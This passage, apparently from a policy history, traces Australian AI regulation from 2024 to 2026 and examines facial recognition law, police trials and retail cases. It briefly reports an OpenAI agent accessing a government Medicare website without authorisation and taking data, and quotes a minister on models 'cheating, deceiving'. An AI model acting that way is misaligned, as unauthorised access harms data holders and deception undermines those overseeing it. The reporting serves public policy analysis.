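In September 2024 the federal government went further and proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. One would require organisations to manage the risks their systems posed to people, communities and society. Another would help people contest decisions made with AI. The options for legislating the guardrails included an AI Act, and the government proposed an independent regulator to monitor and enforce them. Santow served on the government's AI Expert Group while ministers were working on these ideas.

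In its October 2024 submission, *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings*, the Australian Human Rights Commission supported an AI Act. It asked the government to mention human rights expressly in the guardrail on managing risk and to prohibit some uses of AI, such as social scoring. It complained that the government had not implemented most of the 38 recommendations from 2021, and asked for a clear timetable.

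The Commission also repeated its call for an AI Commissioner. It argued that a regulator that only monitored and enforced the rules would not be enough, because businesses and agencies were adopting AI without understanding the risks and needed education. It asked for the office "as proposed" in 2021 but described a Commissioner with a role in enforcement, which Santow's team had left to others. The Commission may have changed its mind after the government itself suggested a regulator, or it may have drafted the submission loosely.

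The government dropped the guardrails in its National AI Plan, released on 2 December 2025. The Australian Human Rights Commission's fact sheet *Technology* (2026) described the plan as a shift from mandatory guardrails to existing legal frameworks. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the part of the plan on risks, allowed for "targeted laws where needed".

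The Australian Government (2026) confirmed this approach on 1 April 2026 in its response to a Senate inquiry into AI, which had reported nearly a year and a half earlier. It said established laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination, would remain the foundation for dealing with AI. It still planned some new legislation, including a duty of care for online platforms and the framework for automated government decisions.

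Ministers' reasoning was close to the Commission's in Part C. Both wanted existing regulators to apply existing law, with expert help. But Santow's team had proposed this alongside new legal duties on agencies and companies.

### The AI Safety Institute

The expert help came from a new AI Safety Institute, which two ministers, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, announced on 25 November 2025. In the Australian Government's press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, they promised that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". That sounded rather like a regulator's role, but the response to the Senate inquiry four months later stated that the institute "will not be a regulator".

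Its funding is $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then $7.9 million a year from 2029–30, according to the Australian Government. The first amount is almost the same as the 2018–19 budget provided over four years to strengthen Australia's AI and machine learning capability.

Australia's AI Safety Institute became fully operational in 2026, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), and by July its head was Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist. It tests new models, helps regulators and agencies respond to risks, and represents Australia in international work on AI safety. Its *About us* page lists joint tests with other countries, including tests of whether AI agents (systems that act with limited supervision) leak data or assist fraud. The institute also has agreements with leading AI companies to collaborate on safety and security.

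Santow welcomed the announcement in a statement from the UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), which he and Davis by then co-directed. He said the new institute would play a key role in protecting Australians from harmful AI and would give policy makers, regulators and agencies technical expertise. He said the lesson of Robodebt was that government should lead in developing and overseeing trustworthy technology. Davis hoped the new institute would give companies practical guidance, and said people would judge it partly on its independence from vested interests. Neither asked for the office they had helped to devise, with its own statute and powers, perhaps because they thought a welcoming statement was the wrong place to do so.

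Kimberlee Weatherall, the University of Sydney law professor who had opposed the 2019 ban on unexplainable decisions, called the institute a critical step in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (July 2026), but questioned whether it had enough money. She put its budget at $29.4 million, slightly below the government's figure. Either figure comes to about $7.4 million a year, compared with her figures of about $11 million for Singapore and $10 million for Canada. The UK's 2025 spending review had allocated around $460 million to its equivalent institute. Speakers at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney, held the week the article was published, had proposed a much larger budget, with strong support.

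| | AI Safety Commissioner (proposed 2021) | AI Safety Institute (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Independent of government | Part of the industry department |
| Legal basis | A mandate in legislation | A government decision and budget funding |
| Powers over companies | Could investigate or audit in some circumstances | Not a regulator; works with AI companies by agreement |
| Help for regulators | Training and advice | Technical information and advice |
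| Guidance for companies | Issued by the Commissioner | Mostly left to the National AI Centre |
| Main concern | Unfair decisions about people | Risks from advanced models, along with everyday harms |

The largest practical difference is that the Commissioner would have been independent, and could have criticised a welfare agency's software in public without losing the job. The institute's staff work for a department whose minister also wants more businesses to adopt AI, a combination of roles that had worried critics of the White Paper. The institute's advice may be just as good, but a minister who dislikes it can more easily keep it from the public.

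The meaning of "safety" has changed too. In 2021 the Commission was mainly concerned with people whom a system treats unfairly, such as the loan applicant. At the July forum, Charlton warned of models that were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". The institute has worked with CSIRO on alignment, which means getting AI to act in line with its users' goals and values, and with the Gradient Institute on what happens when many AI agents interact. These problems are serious, but solving them would do little for someone who has lost a welfare payment because of a badly designed formula.

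The change is only partial. Conroy told the same forum that the institute would also address immediate harms, with attention to the most vulnerable people. Ministers use the word "safety" more broadly still. The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, also from July, included the framework for automated government decisions. Henry Fraser, a legal academic at the Queensland University of Technology, replied that most of these priorities were old policies that the government had neglected for months or years, and that they did not fit well under the label of AI safety.

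It is hard to say how much Santow's project influenced the institute. The Commission wrote in 2026 that the institute might implement the AI Commissioner idea "to some extent". But the UK, the US and Japan had created similar institutes, and Australia had committed in 2024 to joining their international network. That commitment seems a more likely cause than the project's recommendation, which the government had not acted on for four years.

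### The regulator promised in November 2026

The government's reliance on existing law did not last long. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to legislate Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his own department. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant policy change. The standards then mostly covered data centres' energy and water use and the protection of artists' work, according to the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*. The Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the new office would have no statutory powers, as SBS reported, while the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, expected more bureaucracy.

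A security breach led the Australian government to announce an AI safety regulator. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. The company did not tell the government until September, and later apologised. Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November. According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026), it would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company (those with the most advanced models) operating in Australia.

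The companies would have to secure their models during development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. They would also have to disclose their safety frameworks and have outsiders evaluate their models, as White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the change to wider unease about hacking by AI systems. There would be financial penalties, but the government had not yet given details.

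If Parliament passes the legislation, this regulator will have much stronger powers than Santow's team wanted for their Commissioner, but over far fewer organisations. It would regulate the companies that make a technology, whereas the Commission preferred to regulate uses. The two approaches are compatible, because the Commission objected to a single regulator for every use of AI, and a frontier regulator could deal with flaws in a model that many organisations use. But nothing in the announcement would give the new regulator authority over a bank's lending decisions or a federal agency's welfare software.

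## Santow at the Human Technology Institute and the case of facial recognition

In Recommendation 19 of the Final Report, the Commission asked federal, state and territory governments to pass laws on facial recognition and other biometric technology. In Recommendation 20, it asked for a moratorium on uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing, until those laws were in place. Santow continued this work after he left office, and in September 2022 he and two colleagues at the Human Technology Institute (HTI) published an outline of the law he had asked for. Four years later, that law had not been passed, and a state police force had scanned well over a million faces.

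### The move to UTS

UTS announced on 16 July 2021, while Santow was still commissioner, that he would join on 1 September as Industry Professor – Responsible Technology. He would lead AI training for executives, staff in sectors such as finance, and employees in general (University of Technology Sydney, 2021). The university called the Commission's project the most influential in the world on AI and human rights. This praise is weak evidence of the project's influence, because UTS had been a partner in the project and was hiring the man who ran it.

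Santow founded HTI with Nicholas Davis, who had worked with him on the 2019 White Paper. Ed Husic, then the industry minister, launched the institute on 18 October 2022. Sophie Farthing, who had helped write the Final Report, also moved to HTI. The statistician Sally Cripps joined the two founders in leading it, according to an undated speaker biography from FWD50, a conference on digital government. Santow and Davis were still co-directors in November 2025, when they welcomed the AI Safety Institute.

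The institute has three labs, for skills, tools and policy. At the launch, the University of Technology Sydney (2022) thanked three advisory partners for resources and expertise: the accounting firm KPMG, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the software company Atlassian. Microsoft, LexisNexis, the state transport department and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity, were project partners. Several of these organisations had made submissions to Santow's inquiry.

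HTI does much of its work for organisations that want to use AI, some of it with its own sponsors. Its AI Corporate Governance Program published *The State of AI Governance in Australia* in May 2023 and later a case study of the phone company Telstra. HTI also advised Atlassian on a template for checking whether a product could cause harm. In 2024 it organised a symposium on AI regulation with ASIC, the companies regulator. The symposium resembled the help that the Commission had wanted an AI Safety Commissioner to give existing regulators, though a university institute has no official powers.

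Santow also took on several government roles. According to HTI's news page at the University of Technology Sydney, he joined a group advising on myGov, the federal government's online portal, in December 2023 and the AI Expert Group in February 2024. FWD50 lists him on the federal boards on government services and quantum technology, and on the New South Wales committee that reviews the state's AI projects.

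HTI criticised the federal government in the months around these appointments, even though it advises governments. It called for urgent privacy reform in October 2023, and in February 2024 for stronger privacy protections in the bill for a national digital identity scheme. It had also recommended legal and policy guardrails for the New South Wales scheme. HTI takes corporate support as well, and it is harder to tell whether this affects which subjects it studies.

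### Why scanning a crowd is harder than unlocking a phone

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored image. Phones use it to recognise their owners, and airport gates use it to check travellers against their passports. One-to-many matching compares a face with a whole database to identify the person. Some software also tries to infer age, emotions or intentions from a face. *Facial Recognition Technology* (Davis, Perry and Santow, 2022) calls this facial analysis and describes it as largely unproven.

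One-to-many matching can produce many false alerts even if each comparison is very reliable. Here is a made-up example:

- Police scan 100,000 visitors to a festival and compare each face with a watchlist of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are there.
- The chance of a false match in any one comparison is one in a million.
- Each visitor goes through 1,000 comparisons, so about one innocent visitor in 1,000 triggers an alert. That is roughly 100 people.
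- The system also finds 18 of the 20 people on the list who came.

Police therefore get about 118 alerts, and 85% of them are wrong. The software has made very few mistakes relative to the number of comparisons, but innocent visitors vastly outnumber the people police want. A longer watchlist would produce more false alerts.

Real error rates depend heavily on the system and the pictures. Davis and colleagues cited American government tests in which the best algorithms had error rates as low as 0.1%, rising to more than 20% with poor images. False matches were also more common for women and people of colour. Davis and colleagues acknowledged research in which people were worse than software at matching faces, but they were concerned that a system can repeat its mistakes on a scale no human could.

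### How the model law would work

Davis and colleagues proposed that anyone who develops facial recognition for use in Australia, or uses it on people there, should first assess the risk to human rights. This would apply to companies, governments and individuals, although someone unlocking a phone could rely on the manufacturer's assessment. The assessment would cover five things:

- *Place*: streets and shops are riskier than workplaces or homes.
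- *Function*: one-to-many matching is riskier than one-to-one, and facial analysis is riskier than either.
- *Performance*: how accurate the system is in real conditions, including for different groups of people.
- *Decisions*: whether the result contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, and how far software makes that decision.
- *Consent*: whether people know about the system and can freely refuse.

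The highest rating on any of these would normally set the overall level of risk. A very accurate camera on a public street would therefore still be high risk, unless there were good reasons to rate it lower. The level of risk would determine the rules:

| Risk | Example | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Unlocking your own phone | A published assessment, notice, consent and a technical standard; usually another way in for people who refuse |
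| Elevated | A stadium that offers entry by face to ticket holders who agree | The same, plus human review of significant decisions, staff training and a duty of care |
| High | Scanning everyone on a street | Prohibited unless an exception applies |

A low rating would not be enough to justify a system. The user would also have to consider whether it was reasonable, necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Davis and colleagues gave the example of a school that wants to mark the roll by scanning pupils' faces. The school needs to know who is in class, but a teacher can call out the names, so the scanning could fail this test.

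The ban on high-risk uses would have three exceptions. The regulator could authorise a particular system, such as an app that reads facial expressions for a blind person. University researchers could use high-risk systems under ethical supervision. Police and security agencies would have their own rules, and could generally use high-risk systems only for serious crimes, identifying the dead and some searches for missing people.

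Police would need a "face warrant" from a judge or similar independent authority to scan members of the public live or routinely. The warrant would be limited to a set period and a specific purpose. A second, usually more senior, officer would have to review each match before anyone acted on it. Prosecutors could not rely on a match as the only proof of someone's identity, and police could not use the technology to find whistleblowers or journalists' sources.

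Davis and colleagues suggested that the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator, enforce these rules. It could audit assessments, replace a company's risk rating with its own, and handle complaints from people whose faces had been scanned. A company that failed to complete or register a required assessment would face a civil penalty, and the regulator or a court could order it to stop using the system.

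The obvious weakness is that companies would rate their own systems, and a lower rating would mean fewer duties. Publishing the assessments would help, since a rival or a consumer group could spot an implausible one. But Davis and colleagues thought checking every assessment would be unreasonably costly for the regulator, and they left the government to work out the regulator's budget. If the regulator is underfunded, complying with the model law might largely mean filling in paperwork.

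### From a moratorium to a risk-based law

In 2021 Santow wanted a moratorium until legislation was ready. A year later he and his co-authors described moratoria as a "limited and blunt instrument". San Francisco's restrictions on city agencies, for example, did not apply to private companies. The model law would still prohibit high-risk uses by default, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But Recommendation 20 was meant to protect people while Parliament considered legislation, which the model law could not do.

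HTI also considered a complete ban, which University of Technology Sydney (2022) listed as one of three options, along with doing nothing and adopting a model law. Davis and colleagues objected that a complete ban would stop useful applications, including tools that help blind people recognise those around them and software that helps doctors notice signs of rare genetic disorders.

Some digital rights groups want much stricter limits. In Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026), Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch said there were "very few" responsible uses of facial recognition and none in public places. He also warned that employers could easily use the technology on their own staff, for example to track toilet breaks. A ban on scanning in public places would be easier to enforce than the model law and would not affect phones or most medical uses. HTI's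 examples are therefore a good argument against a complete ban, but a weaker one against Sulston's position.

Microsoft, which sells facial recognition technology, had donated to a UTS programme on responsible technology and had a policy director among the model law's expert advisers. It had an obvious interest in a law that stopped short of a ban, but the model law would also have required it to assess and register its own products. The advisers also included a senior lawyer from the Human Rights Law Centre and an official from New South Wales Police. In *Australia needs dedicated facial recognition technology law*, the Centre urged the Attorney-General to regulate urgently.

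No Australian government appears to have adopted the moratorium or the model law. In December 2020, South Australia had already begun requiring venues with 30 or more gambling machines to use facial recognition to identify people who were barred or had excluded themselves. In late 2023, federal Parliament passed a law on the government's own identity-matching services, after Santow had asked a Senate inquiry for stronger privacy protections. That law does not regulate cameras in shops or on police vans.

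### The police trial in Western Australia

Western Australia Police began Australia's first trial of live facial recognition in public places on 22 June 2026. They parked a marked van near crowds and compared passing faces with an alert list of more than 4,000 people, according to The Greek Herald's *Zempilas backs WA facial recognition trial*. The list included suspects in serious offences, people with outstanding warrants and missing people. Police commissioner Col Blanch argued that identifying someone could otherwise take hours, by which time "that person has moved on".

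By 31 October the cameras had scanned 1,380,882 faces at 43 locations. They generated 292 alerts, nine of which were wrong, and police made 122 arrests, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Half the alerts, 146, led officers to registered sex offenders, and ten people were identified for welfare checks.

Police gave the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Those nine were about 3% of all alerts. That is still far better than in the festival example, and better than HTI seems to have expected in 2022. Davis and colleagues had imagined a system with a 1% error rate producing 10,000 wrong results a week at an airport with a million weekly travellers. At the rate police reported, a million faces would produce six or seven false alerts.

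The police set a high threshold for a match, which reduces false alerts but lets more wanted people walk past unnoticed. Their results do not show how many they missed or whether the nine mistakes fell mainly on one group, though nine would be too few to tell much about that.

False alerts now look like a weaker objection to this kind of policing than they did in 2022. The objection to mass surveillance remains, since police scanned about 11,300 faces for every arrest. Police say the system immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not trigger an alert. Deletion makes it harder to use the cameras to track people's movements, but someone who wants to attend a protest unidentified still has to trust police to keep the watchlist narrow.

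Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) called the Western Australian police trial of facial recognition "an outrageous act of police overreach". McConvey (2026) reported that the state's privacy commissioner had not been consulted.

The police had internal rules that required a superintendent or more senior officer to approve each deployment and consider why the location was suitable and what categories of people belonged on the list. These questions matter because in 2020 an English court found that South Wales Police had left individual officers too much discretion over both. Under the model law, though, someone outside the police would have made the decision. Blanch's point about speed is a weak objection to that, because police planned these deployments and announced them in advance, so they would probably have had time to ask a judge.

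Australia's federal system is another obstacle. Davis and colleagues noted that state governments generally regulate their own agencies, so a federal law might not cover state police. They wanted the states either to refer their powers to the federal Parliament or to pass matching laws. Western Australia could also have adopted the moratorium on its own.

### Bunnings and Kmart

The OAIC had already acted against facial recognition in 2021, when it found that Clearview AI had breached the Privacy Act. Clearview, an American company, had a database of over three billion images, many taken from social media and other websites. The OAIC also ordered the Australian Federal Police to stop using Clearview's service.

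In July 2022, after an investigation by the consumer group CHOICE, the OAIC opened cases against the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount chain Kmart. Bunnings had used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to look for repeat offenders. In November 2024 the Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings had broken the law. Shoppers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, and scanning thousands of people was disproportionate to the problem, according to Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*. In September 2025 the Commissioner also ruled against Kmart, which had scanned everyone entering 28 stores to detect refund fraud.

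Bunnings appealed, and on 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal set aside the earlier determination (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). On the most important point, the Tribunal decided that an exception in the Privacy Act allowed Bunnings to use the technology against crime by repeat offenders. But according to the OAIC, the Tribunal agreed with the Commissioner that Bunnings had failed to give customers proper notice and should have carried out a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

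Lawyers and the regulator read the decision narrowly. LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful* said the decision depended closely on Bunnings' circumstances and set a high bar for others. In July the OAIC updated its guidance for retailers to reflect the ruling.

Bunnings announced on 1 December that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. It had recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in its stores in 2025–26. It said it would delete the images of anyone not on its watchlist within two seconds. The OAIC replied that other retailers should treat the ruling as a "useful case study, rather than a green light", as Information Age reported.

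Staff safety is a serious reason to use facial recognition, and a stronger one than Kmart's interest in preventing refund fraud. John Pane of Electronic Frontiers Australia objected that Bunnings already had cameras, which help to investigate crimes but do not prevent them. Facial recognition might do more than ordinary cameras if it warns staff when a violent customer returns. The number of incidents shows the size of the problem, but not how many incidents the technology would prevent.

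Under the model law, Bunnings would probably have needed the regulator's permission. Davis and colleagues gave shops open to the public the highest risk rating for place, and said that companies preventing losses in their stores could not use the police exception. Bunnings could still have applied for authorisation, with evidence that its system would reduce violence and that less intrusive measures were not enough. Under the existing law, Bunnings could decide for itself that an exception applied and start scanning. The Tribunal's ruling came more than four years after the original trial ended.
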